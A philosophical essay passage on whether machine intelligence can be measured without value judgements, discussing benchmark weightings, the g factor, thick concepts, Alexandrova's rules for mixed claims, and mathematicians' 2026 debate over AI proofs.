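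The newest models are no easier to rank. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). GPT-6.2 Astra came second, but it led the tests of scientific research, robotics and interactive 3D design (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a rival benchmark, GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they picked the fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact, and left out industries such as government and real estate. They also say GPT-6.2 Astra is bad at software engineering.

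Further down the table, different weights can greatly change the size of a gap without reversing it. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall on the index, which Raschka (2026) breaks down into 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Its overall score is 45% of Claude Opus 5.5's, but its science score is 22% of Opus's.

### Which systems are in the sample

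Rankings are less stable among the leaders partly because a common factor describes a population rather than any one system. Suppose that among models released in the same year, two skills are unrelated and scores on each have a standard deviation of 5. If the average score on both is 20 in the first year and rises by 20 points a year, the two skills correlate at 0.95 across all four years of models. A factor analyst would find one dominant factor, although a model's score on one test would not help predict how it compared with its contemporaries on the other.

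Real score tables have some of this structure. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses the name G for the first principal component of such a table, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. It describes a gradient from low scores to high ones that reflects "correlated improvement". It notes that developers no longer run the early benchmarks on recent models, and that the recent benchmarks did not exist for early models. The tests that define G therefore change along with the models.

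A narrower sample has the opposite effect. When three-quarters of the variance on each test is common, as with the 156 models above, the correlation between two tests is 0.75. In a leading group where the common part has only a fifth of its usual standard deviation, that correlation falls to 0.11. For totals of ten tests each, it falls from 0.97 to 0.55, and the two totals rank nearly a third of pairs of models in opposite orders. This month's best models are such a group, so the weights matter to anyone choosing between them, but a historian comparing models from 2020 with models from 2026 can safely ignore the weights.

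### What could produce the factor

Spearman attributed the correlations between test scores to a common cause. For language models, size is an obvious candidate, because a larger model trained on more data tends to improve at nearly everything. The comprehension factor in the study of 29 models correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. In Ilić and Gignac's larger sample, however, size explained only 25% of the variance in general ability, so much of the variance has other sources.

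Shared preparation could also explain the correlation. Developers train on much the same text, and many also train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Exam scores would likewise correlate if some students crammed for every exam, but the correlation would reflect diligence more than talent. Gignac and Szodorai similarly distinguish intelligence, which they define by success at novel tasks, from achievement or expertise. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, 60% of the weight is on tests whose questions or answers are not public. This helps a little by making the answers harder to memorise, but developers can still train their models on similar questions.

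In 2025, Zhang, Hardt and Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo tested the effect of preparation by giving 61 language models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The benchmarks often ranked the models differently without that training, but the rankings agreed much better after it, and a single factor accounted for nearly all the differences in their scores. This is probably the best evidence for a common quantity in language models, since it suggests that uneven preparation had been hiding it. However, the experiment measures a model's potential, and someone who wants to use a model as it comes still faces the uneven skills. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment on models whose developers don't release the weights.

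Scores can also rise together without any common cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests might each draw on many small, independent elements of the mind. If there are 1,000 elements and each test uses a random 500, two tests share about 250 and correlate at about 0.5. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another mechanism, mutualism, in 2006. In their model each ability has its own natural limit, but abilities help one another grow, as a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. With two abilities, the levels they settle at are

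x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

where K₁ and K₂ are the separate limits and m is the strength of the help. If the limits are unrelated and vary equally, the abilities correlate at 2m/(1 + m²). For m = 0.5 that is 0.8, a stronger correlation than human tests usually show, and yet nothing in the model corresponds to g.

Why the tests correlate doesn't affect the stability of a ranking, since the formula for totals depends only on the correlations. But it does affect whether the total measures something. If there is a common cause, g is a quantity that the tests detect, as thermometers detect temperature, whereas under mutualism it is a summary of how abilities have developed, closer to a price index. The two explanations also predict different effects when one skill changes. Under mutualism with m = 0.5, training that raises the first limit by 3 points raises the first ability by 4 and the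 second by 2. Under a common cause, practice that affects only one test's specific part should leave the other scores unchanged. Psychologists can rarely run such an experiment cleanly on children, but AI developers can train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training included practice in one skill, such as mathematics.

The cause of the correlations also affects how long they are likely to last. If they arise because every developer follows the same recipe, they could weaken as soon as some developers specialise. Height and arm length, by contrast, will stay correlated because the same growth process produces both.

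In 2018 the philosopher Davide Serpico argued that general ability, as intelligence researchers understand it, does not mark a natural division in psychology. He also considered a looser view, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, as breeding and shared ancestry do for the traits of a species. He doubted that intelligence was a kind in this sense either, and suggested that it need not be a kind in any sense. The looser view may suit language models better than people, because we know quite a lot about what holds their abilities together: large networks, similar text and similar training methods. Such a cluster has no exact boundary, though. It can justify calling one model generally more capable than another when the difference is large, but it doesn't determine how much weight to give physics relative to programming when the difference is small.

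### Generality in a single system

One way to avoid depending on a population is to define generality for each system separately. Arrange tasks by difficulty and plot the share that the system solves at each level. The area under this curve is its capability. Its spread measures how far the curve is from a clean step:

spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of the tasks solved − capability))

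Suppose one system solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, and another solves half the tasks at every level up to 10. The second might be a program that handles any letter series based on arithmetic, however hard, but fails on easy series that follow some other pattern. Both systems have a capability of 5, but the first has a spread of 0, which makes it perfectly general, while the second has a spread of 5. Both measures are calculated from each system's own results alone.

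If two systems are perfectly general, the more capable one solves every task that the other solves, so it is at least as good under every weighting. If machines became more general as they improved, the choice of weights would gradually stop mattering, even for comparing the best ones. That would be a better reason to treat machine intelligence as a natural quantity than a factor whose size depends on the sample.

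The result now depends on the difficulty scale, as it did before on the weights. People find it easy to recognise a face and very hard to multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, while a pocket calculator can do only the multiplication. If difficulty is based on how often people succeed, the calculator is a narrow specialist that solves some very hard problems, but on a scale based on calculators, people would look like the specialists. Using the success rates of a mixed group again makes the result depend on the population chosen. Using the length of the shortest program that solves a task avoids that, but the length depends on the reference machine.

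## What it means to call intelligence a thick concept

Reference machines, physical goals and difficulty scales all require a choice that the facts don't settle. That choice may be a mere convention, so it doesn't yet make intelligence an evaluative concept. The view that the weights should express what people care about needs a further argument about the concept itself, usually that "intelligent", like "healthy", is a thick term.

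The label "thick concept" dates from 1985, when the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, discussed concepts such as coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. He called their use both world-guided and action-guiding. Someone who calls a soldier a coward can be wrong about what the soldier did, so whether the word applies depends on the facts. The word also gives people a reason to act, for instance by not putting that soldier in charge. Thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" express a verdict with very little description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, by Pekka Väyrynen, also counts "shrewd", "gullible" and "open-minded" as thick, and these are closely related to "intelligent". It reports that philosophers have found thick concepts in the sciences too, including well-being, biodiversity and sustainability.

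### How description and evaluation combine

Philosophers disagree about how one word can both describe and evaluate. Separabilists hold that a thick concept combines a description and an evaluation that can be separated, at least in principle. To call an act selfish is to say that the agent put himself before others, and that this was bad. R. M. Hare, an early separabilist, supported this view with a story about a schoolboy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face. The teacher called this rude, and the boy later conceded with a grin that it was. Hare thought the boy had accepted the description without the condemnation. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, replies that the boy may have meant that rudeness is bad but that his classmate deserved it.

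Inseparabilists deny that a thick concept's descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated. Williams objects to the assumption that every thick concept must have a neutral counterpart that picks out the same things. He argues that how people extend a word to new cases depends on the interest that gives the word its point. An outsider, such as an anthropologist, can learn to predict how a community will use its word without sharing the community's values. But the outsider has to imagine those values, and can't treat the word as just a strange way of sorting neutral facts.

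Putnam tests this on "cruel". Hare had suggested that the word's descriptive part was something like causing deep suffering. But before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain and were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be very cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. The description therefore includes acts that aren't cruel and can miss acts that are. Putnam adds that "deep suffering" is itself an evaluative phrase, since it doesn't just mean a lot of pain.

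A third account, which I'll call the usage view, holds that the evaluation is not part of the word's meaning.

Väyrynen defends a version of the view that words like "chaste" convey an evaluation that isn't part of their meaning. People who call someone chaste usually approve of sexual restraint, and everyone knows this, so listeners infer the approval. The evidence is that speakers can sometimes set the evaluation aside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone disappointed by a tame carnival can say that it wasn't lewd and that they hope it will be next year. If "lewd" meant something bad, that should sound incoherent. But "cruel and not bad in any way for it" does sound like a contradiction, which counts against the view. Speakers' intuitions about such sentences are not always firm, and the dispute is still open.

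### What each account implies for the weights

If the usage view is true of "intelligent", the word's meaning is descriptive, and people use it as praise only out of habit. Someone measuring intelligence can then use the description to choose the weights and ignore the praise. The simplest separabilist account also allows this, because the measurer can keep the descriptive part of the meaning and drop the evaluative part.

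Only inseparabilism makes a value-free weighting impossible in principle. A researcher could still find weights that reproduce every judgement of intelligence people have made so far, just as many functions fitted the three labelled inputs in an earlier section. But if no neutral pattern unites those judgements, the weights will eventually give wrong results on a new kind of task, unless the researcher understands what people valued in the old ones. The researcher could also keep surveying people's rankings and refitting the weights, but the weights would then depend on those people's values and so would not be value-free.

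Some separabilists come close to this position. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that to call a distribution of goods just is to say that it is good and that certain features, which the word does not specify, make it good. Similarly, "intelligent" might mean "good because of some unspecified mix of mental abilities." Someone would have to judge which mix is good before setting any weights, but could then describe the mix in neutral terms that people with other values could apply. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the outsider's difficulty as proof of inseparabilism.

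Even if a value-free weighting is possible, there may be more than one. "Athletic" is usually a compliment, but the same entry treats it as a non-evaluative word, and its meaning doesn't determine whether a sprinter is more athletic than a gymnast. If "intelligent" works like that, the choice of weights could be purely conventional. The literature on thick concepts gives little help here. People can be selfish with money or with their feelings, and Väyrynen says that philosophers have barely begun to study how such dimensions combine into an overall verdict.

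### More intelligent, and intelligent at all

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li restrict their claim to the graded sense of "intelligence", in which one person or system has more of it than another. The word also has a categorical sense, which marks a difference in kind. People use this sense when they ask whether there is intelligent life on other planets, or say that machine learning is a type of artificial intelligence. A spam filter that misses half the spam is still artificial intelligence in this sense, so the term does not imply praise.

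We need a boundary to use "intelligent" in the categorical sense, but weights to use it in the graded sense. Similarly, even if biologists agreed on what makes something alive, a doctor couldn't use that to tell which of two living patients is healthier. So even a proof that intelligent beings form a natural kind would not supply a scale for ranking them. And evidence that "more intelligent" is praise doesn't show that the search for intelligent life depends on anyone's values.

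Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces the graded sense of "intelligence" to a shift from faculties such as mind, which all humans were thought to have in full, to a faculty that some people have more of than others. The word became common in English as part of this shift, in the late nineteenth century.

### Intelligence and the right to rule

Cave argues that people have long used the idea of mental ability to justify power. Plato wanted rulers with good memories who learned quickly, which was radical at the time. A generation later, Aristotle used differences in reason to defend the existing rule of masters over slaves and men over women. For most of the next two thousand years, piety and inherited or divine right mattered more. Aristotle's argument became attractive again from the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted an alternative to hereditary rule and European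 powers wanted a justification for their colonies.

Francis Galton, who invented the term "eugenics", set out in 1869 to show that mental ability was inherited and determined success in life. Alfred Binet's 1905 test had the more modest purpose of finding children who needed special education. American psychologists, several of them active eugenicists, turned the test into a way of ranking everyone. During the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results in 1923 to rank supposed races by intelligence, and his work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted the analysis was baseless.

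One objection is that a history of misuse doesn't show that a concept is evaluative, since people have also used skin colour and ancestry, which are descriptive concepts, to justify hierarchies. Cave accepts part of this, writing that the history does not discredit psychometrics as a whole, and takes no position on the science of general intelligence.

Nineteenth-century scientists measured skulls because they took size as a sign of mental ability. A large skull was no merit in itself, so they needed to link it to intelligence. They seem to have felt much less need to explain why intelligence was a merit. This suggests that the idea of intelligence already carried praise, though it can't show whether the praise was part of the word's meaning or only of its use.

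### Praise for what

"Intelligent" can express at least three kinds of approval, which don't always go together. Epistemic approval is for forming beliefs and reasoning from them well. Putnam finds epistemic values in science, such as simplicity, and distinguishes them from ethical values. Practical approval is for getting useful things done. The approval can also be moral or social, as when people treat the intelligent as more deserving of respect or power.

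In Legg and Hutter's example of the twenty $10 notes, the player who says yes in the thirteenth round deserves credit for reasoning well, despite being shot. A pocket calculator is very useful, but few people would admire its thinking. A skilled fraudster may reason brilliantly but deserve no respect.

These kinds of approval lead to different weights. Someone who cares about good reasoning would give weight to puzzles that reveal it, even if nobody needs the answers, while someone who cares about usefulness would favour the jobs that people want done. Social worth concerns how to treat whoever gets a high score, rather than how to set the weights. A person can therefore accept that intelligence is a thick concept, and even that its weights should express epistemic values, but reject everything that Aristotle and Brigham inferred from it.

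### Experiments on thick terms

Philosophers long relied on their own intuitions about these words. Willemsen and Reuter (2020), in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, were among the first to collect data. A common method is to ask people whether a speaker contradicts herself when she takes back part of what her sentence suggests. She does if she calls something a couch and denies that it is furniture, but not if she says that Robin tried to get into a club and adds that this doesn't mean Robin failed.

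Using a thick term and then taking back its evaluation usually sounds odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that taking it back is easier with positive terms, such as "friendly" and "courageous", than with negative ones, such as "rude" and "selfish". If "intelligent" follows this pattern, its praise should be easier to take back than the insult in "stupid". Väyrynen cautions that such results don't show that the evaluation is part of the term's meaning, because speakers may be able to set it aside less directly, as in the carnival example.

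Willemsen and Martens tested whether thick terms guide action in *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?* They told 400 people about Sally, who is considering an option and writes down that it would be cruel, or honest, or conventional. Participants rated how strongly this would count against or for the option, from −4 to 4. Negative thick terms averaged −2.43, positive ones 2.39 and descriptive terms 1.11. But in a later experiment, speakers could easily deny that they meant to give a reason for acting. The eight thick terms did not include "intelligent".

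Nor did the 45 adjectives that Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) looked up in a large collection of American English for *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*. The researchers expected "truly" and "really" to appear before evaluative words more often than before descriptive ones. Each word's score is the average of its rates for the two modifiers, scaled so that a typical word in the list gets 1. "Courageous" scored 2.02 and "wooden" scored 0. With two extreme cases excluded, a statistical model that used only this score correctly classified 39 of 43 words as evaluative or non-evaluative. The words it misclassified included "cruel", which scored 0.56, and "loud", which scored 1.02.

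The words on the list most closely related to "intelligent" were "stupid", at 1.63, and "wise", at 0.89, and the model classed both as evaluative. The result for "stupid" is weaker than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from "really", which people also often put before "loud". They put "truly" before "stupid" only 0.40 times in a thousand, about as often as before "rich". They put it before "wise" 1.17 times in a thousand, which is above average.

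*Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) gave "smart" as an example of a thick term. The study compared thick terms in English, Dutch and Italian with descriptive terms that were equally pleasant or unpleasant, and found that people handled the two groups differently. It found no reliable difference between moral and epistemic thick terms, which makes it more plausible that words for mental ability work like "cruel" and "kind". It also found no reliable difference between positive and negative terms, so the asymmetry in the earlier experiments is uncertain.

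People therefore probably use "intelligent" to evaluate, but no one has yet tested this directly. Anyone could do so easily, since Reuter and colleagues chose a collection that others can search. But because these experiments test only whether a word conveys praise, even a clear result would not show which abilities earn that praise or how much each one counts.

### Whether achieving goals is a plain fact

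Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition seems to contain no praise, because whether a program won a game or found its way out of a maze is a matter of fact. If the definition is right, one might conclude that intelligence is a descriptive concept after all.

The facts about each task are descriptive, but the definition doesn't specify how to combine them. "A wide range" could mean many kinds of task or many versions of one kind, so two people who agree on every result can still disagree about which range is wider. The definition also doesn't settle whether a particular success shows intelligence. A lottery winner achieves a goal that most players don't, but nobody calls the winner intelligent for it. Legg and Hutter handle luck by averaging over environments, which is sensible, but they chose the average so that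 good reasoning would score higher.

The trouble with Legg and Hutter's definition shows that it is incomplete, but does not settle whether values or conventions should complete it. Inseparabilists might see the same failure that Putnam found with "cruel", where every neutral description needs correcting by someone who already understands the point of the word. That reading goes too far, because plenty of descriptive words, such as "game" and "chair", also resist definition. Väyrynen suggests that thick terms may be hard to paraphrase simply because their application varies with context. "Generous", for example, can concern money or time.

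Even a perfect descriptive definition would not show that the word "intelligence" is free of evaluation. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must accept that it is rude, and that calling it rude condemns it. Her critics doubt that a neutral description can commit anyone to a condemnation, but they mostly agree that a word can have a clear descriptive test and still be used to praise or blame.

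### Defining a technical term

Scientists could also give "intelligence" a new meaning that carries no praise. Hare noticed that "good effluent" is a technical description in manuals on sewage disposal. If "good" can lose its evaluative force, "intelligent" surely can too. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li discuss such a proposal by Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham, who want researchers to study Spearman's g because its boundaries are statistical and need not vary between cultures.

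Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g doesn't determine the boundaries of the narrower abilities that researchers also study. They add that researchers can't use statistics to decide which abilities are significant enough to study, because that depends partly on what they want the results for. Both points are fair, but neither shows that g itself is evaluative. Once researchers have chosen the tests and the population, calculating g requires no more value judgement than calculating an average height.

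Putnam raises a different worry by imagining a conversation between a historian and Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to rebuild the language of science from precisely defined terms. The historian calls a Roman emperor cruel and says that this is a description. Carnap asks whether "cruel" is an observation term, like "blue", or a theoretical term introduced by explicit postulates, like "charge". It is neither, and the historian uses it to help readers understand how the emperor behaved and how others saw him. A defined substitute might be useful for some other purpose, but it would not give readers that understanding.

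The same is true of a technical term for intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition of Υ can't be wrong, because they stipulated what Υ means. But if a laboratory announces that its system is more intelligent than people, most readers will take this as high praise, even if a footnote defines the term. "Good effluent" causes less confusion because few people outside the sewage industry read the manuals.

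One way to tell whether a technical term has replaced the ordinary one is to see which one people keep when the two conflict. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench beside it, but people trust the thermometer that shows the same temperature for both, because temperature explains a great deal, including why the railing feels colder. When Choi's formula ranks long multiplication far above medical diagnosis, most people would change the formula rather than their opinion.

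## How values set the weights, and when they may

Calling a system intelligent may praise it, but scientists could still hope to keep that praise out of their measurements. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that IQ researchers have not managed to do so. In *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence*, Anderson (2002) discusses feminist philosophers' view that science is not, and should not be, neutral among social and political values. These two claims need separate support, because values could influence a science even if they should not.

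IQ researchers have to decide which abilities count. As Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li retell Anderson's argument, experts disagree about this because people's values and interests help determine what "intelligence" covers. The choice also depends on the test's purpose. For much of the twentieth century, British schools used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses and shorter, less academic ones. Doctors, who use cognitive tests to help detect dementia, have no reason to want the same mix of questions.

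Psychologists also have to show that a test measures something worth measuring. They often do this by showing that its scores predict health, education or success at work, which Anderson describes as outcomes "that people deem important". The choice of outcome can set the weights directly. Suppose that scores for vocabulary and reaction speed have the same spread and are unrelated to each other. Vocabulary correlates at 0.6 with school grades and 0.2 with length of life, while speed correlates at 0.2 with grades and 0.4 with length of life. The weighted sum that best predicts grades gives vocabulary three times as much weight as speed, while the one that best predicts length of life gives vocabulary half as much weight as speed. Psychologists can calculate both sets of weights from data, but they can't use the data to decide whether to care more about grades or length of life.

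Anderson also describes how IQ can become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Teachers who wrongly expect little of black pupils may discourage them from working. If a school then gives fewer resources to pupils with low scores, those pupils will do worse on later tests, and IQ will seem to explain a result that the school produced. In this case, we have reason to distrust the scores because people's attitudes influence them.

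### Three benchmarks

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find similar choices in machine learning. SuperGLUE, a benchmark for progress towards general-purpose understanding of English, averages a model's scores on eight language tasks. HELM, the later collection that Burnell's team analysed, also tests whether a model can detect toxic language, which has a weight of zero in SuperGLUE. HELM's designers chose tasks for their social importance and described the choice as contestable and incomplete. Deborah Raji and colleagues complained that SuperGLUE's designers seemed to have chosen its tasks mainly for convenience.

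If Raji and colleagues are right, SuperGLUE's weights were conventional and did not express anyone's values. Even so, developers compete on whatever a popular benchmark rewards, so one that doesn't measure toxic language gives them less reason to reduce it, whatever its designers intended.

Toxic language detection also illustrates the choice of a standard of validity, meaning what counts as evidence that a test measures what it should. Researchers usually test a model on examples held back from the data they trained it on. Suppose Americans labeled all of that data. One model agrees with 95% of the American labels but 70% of labels from India, while another agrees with 88% and 86%. The usual test puts the first model ahead, but a test with equal numbers of labels from both countries puts the second ahead by 87% to 82.5%. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that the choice between such tests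 depends on where people want the model to work well.

A benchmark can also influence which systems get built. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite work reporting that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involved matching sequences. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, are especially good at this, and the two authors ask how far GLUE helped transformers dominate the field. Researchers could compare types of model as they are now, or as they would be if every type had received the same investment. The second comparison might be fairer, but researchers can't make it because no one knows what decades of extra work on the neglected types would have produced.

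Researchers calculate Spearman's g from tasks they have already chosen, so it does not remove the need to choose. A common factor calculated from SuperGLUE would reflect skill at detecting toxic language only to the extent that this skill correlated with performance on the other eight tasks.

### Definitions of general AI

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, extend the argument to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If economic value means wages, this definition counts writing advertisements but not raising one's own children. Meredith Morris and colleagues, who proposed the Levels of AGI scale in 2023, rejected a purely economic standard because people value other things too. But they left out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin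 and colleagues find this omission mysterious, since physical tasks are no harder to test. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, had proposed a physical test in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee.

Morris and colleagues wanted shared terms for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that one standard would be best for all three. For example, skill at breaking into computer networks deserves a lot of weight in a risk assessment, but perhaps not much in a measure of progress towards useful machines.

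The people who write these definitions mostly have more influence over AI than the people it is likely to harm. This raises the objection that if values may set the weights, developers will use their own. OpenAI's definition is demanding, so it isn't obviously self-serving, but it applies one company's view of which work matters to a technology the company expects to affect everyone.

Openness about values is only a partial remedy. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Elabbar's study of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where 89% of government reviews of the summary for policymakers came from developed countries. Elabbar argues that disclosing such value choices does little for readers who lack the expertise to work out what a different choice would have changed. This problem is less severe for a weighted score, because anyone with the separate results can try other weights, but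 it is just as severe for untested tasks, which have no results to reweight.

### Why consequences are not enough

So far the argument shows that people's values and interests do affect measures of intelligence. To show that they should, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues adapt an argument about the consequences of mistakes. A warning that a drug may cause heart attacks should require less evidence than a warning about a mild side effect. They conclude that social and political values should influence definitions of AGI, because those definitions could also have large social effects.

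That argument seems right up to a point, but it needs a restriction. A minister who fears that news of AGI would cause a financial panic has a reason to define AGI so that no machine qualifies, and a company selling AI has a reason to define it so that its own machine does. Both are thinking about consequences, but their reasons for wanting a particular result have no bearing on which abilities matter.

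In a 2004 paper, Anderson complained that feminist philosophers of science had mostly taken value judgements for granted, and that this had held back the search for criteria for telling legitimate uses of values from illegitimate ones. One of Anderson's own criteria is that the evidence in a study must have a fair chance of counting against the hypothesis being tested. Under this criterion, a benchmark's builders may decide to give programming half the weight before they find out which model wins. If they look at the results first and pick weights that put their own model on top, no evidence could have counted against the claim that their model is best.

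### Claims that mix facts and values

Well-being researchers have faced this problem for longer. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, defines a mixed claim as a hypothesis about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. The judgement may be moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for a person). "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim because psychologists define well-being as a favourable balance of emotions, satisfaction with life, or functioning well, and each definition presupposes a judgement about what is good for a person. "Training on more mathematics makes a model more intelligent" is also a mixed claim if the weights in the measure of intelligence express what people care about.

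Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, wanted scientists to avoid relying on such judgements. One way is to make only conditional claims, such as that if well-being is satisfaction with life, then long commutes are associated with less of it. Similarly, one could reply that a machine's intelligence score is a matter of fact once someone has stated the weights, just as an engine's efficiency is once we have said what counts as useful output.

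This is a good answer to people who dismiss any value-laden score as mere opinion. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept something close to it, since they think only considerations about truth should decide the results once researchers have settled the background questions. But this answer doesn't determine which weights to use.

Alexandrova considers three ways for a follower of Nagel to choose a standard. Scientists could adopt their community's view of well-being, but its members disagree, and any rule for settling the disagreement involves a value judgement. They could study every theory of well-being, but there are too many, including some on which well-being is knowledge of God or a meditative state. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials. Alexandrova objects that value questions arise throughout the research, and that scientists often know facts that help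 answer them. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions.

Trying every option works better for task weights than for theories of well-being, because a spreadsheet can recalculate a score under any weights in seconds. But reweighting SuperGLUE's tasks can't show how well a model detects toxic language, which none of them tests. After the tasks and weights are chosen, someone still has to make value judgments, such as whether a refusal to answer is a failure and whether a confident mistake is worse. People who have used these systems at work probably know more about how much trouble each causes than people who have only thought about it.

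People also tend to drop the conditions when they quote the result. A journalist will write that one model is more intelligent than another and leave out "if science counts for a quarter".

### Three rules

Alexandrova identifies two main dangers in mixed claims about well-being. One is imposition, in which scientists build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, in which scientists don't notice that they have made a value judgement at all. An economist at the UK Treasury, for instance, insisted to a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis is simply what evaluation means. Alexandrova proposes three rules:

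1. Make the value judgements in the methods and measures explicit, and acknowledge the alternatives.
2. Check whether the finding stays the same when people's values differ.
3. If it doesn't, put the choice of values to a discussion that includes the people it affects.

The second rule can sometimes make the third unnecessary. Researchers on child well-being look for conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others, hoping that these count as good on any major theory. *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, on The Brains Blog, discusses a more general reply Alexandrova has heard, that happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of flourishing correlate well enough anyway. But correlated measures can still lead to different conclusions on a particular question. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improved people's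 evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes people better off may depend on the measure.

Alexandrova's example for the third rule is "What matters to you?", a consultation the UK's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The office published possible measures of national well-being and asked people whether the list was complete and whether it struck the right balance between objective and subjective items. The final measure includes happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning as well as life expectancy and education. The office dealt with the experts' disagreements by including as many items as was practical. This was a sensible way to choose the items, but it did not settle how much each should count towards a single figure. The consultation also relied on an online questionnaire, and the people who choose to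 fill one in may not be typical.

For harder choices, Alexandrova suggests deliberative polls, in which a representative group hears from experts and discusses the options with a trained moderator. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Alexandrova and Mark Fabian later argued that researchers' personal values are not enough when research on a thick concept affects communities. The values need legitimacy, and Alexandrova and Fabian think this requires a political process that includes everyone with a stake in the research. In well-being research, the people whom scientists measure are an obvious group to include. AI benchmarks measure machines, so the equivalent group is the people whose work, studies or care the machines will affect.

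None of these rules excludes wishful thinking, so Alexandrova adds a condition of impartiality. Once researchers have made the value decisions about measures, methods and the level of evidence they require, moral and political values must not further influence whether they accept a hypothesis. The earlier decisions can still rule out some findings. A follower of Aristotle who believes that only virtuous people flourish will inevitably find low well-being in a community of sociopaths. The definition may be bad, but a researcher who applies it consistently isn't fudging the data.

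### The mathematicians' declaration

In September 2026, mathematicians began arguing publicly about whether solving famous problems was the right thing to reward. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They also complained that rushed announcements left no time to isolate new ideas or credit earlier work. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

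The signatories were writing about the goals of mathematics, not how to score machines. But the AI companies they criticized were using famous problems as a benchmark, and anyone who agrees with the declaration has a reason to give those problems less weight when measuring mathematical intelligence.

A story about Fermat's Last Theorem shows the difference between solving and understanding. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove it at about age 11. The theorem implies that no two positive cubes add up to a third, so Gowers looked at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. These have differences of 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. Gowers worked out from examples that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to the constant n! (for cubes, 1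 × 2 × 3 = 6). A benchmark that counted only proofs would have given this attempt a zero, although Gowers learned a lot from it.

For most of the history of mathematics, it hardly mattered whether a measure counted solving problems or understanding them, because the two were correlated. People who solved a famous problem usually had new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years explaining and simplifying them. If AI systems can produce proofs much faster than anyone can absorb them, the correlation weakens and the choice of weights starts to matter.

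A sceptic could object that mathematicians changed the standard only when machines began to meet it, and the timing does look bad. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that the declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, points out that the problem was one of seven for which mathematicians themselves had decided to offer a million dollars each.

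However, the standard is older than the machines' success. Collas (2026) quotes a 1994 essay in which William Thurston wrote that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding". In June 2026, Harris's *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) also called human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. A month earlier, Tao had spoken of goals beyond those that computers can resolve efficiently (Simons Foundation, *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference*, 2026). Thurston's essay is the best evidence of the three, because by 2026 mathematicians could already see the machines' success coming.

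But people don't always reward what they say they value. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but objects that departments count papers and citations and that journals compete for results. Doğan writes that it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. So the declared weights stayed much the same while the weights in use favoured results, which makes the charge of moving the goalposts partly fair. Mathematicians could best answer it by rewarding understanding in people's careers too.

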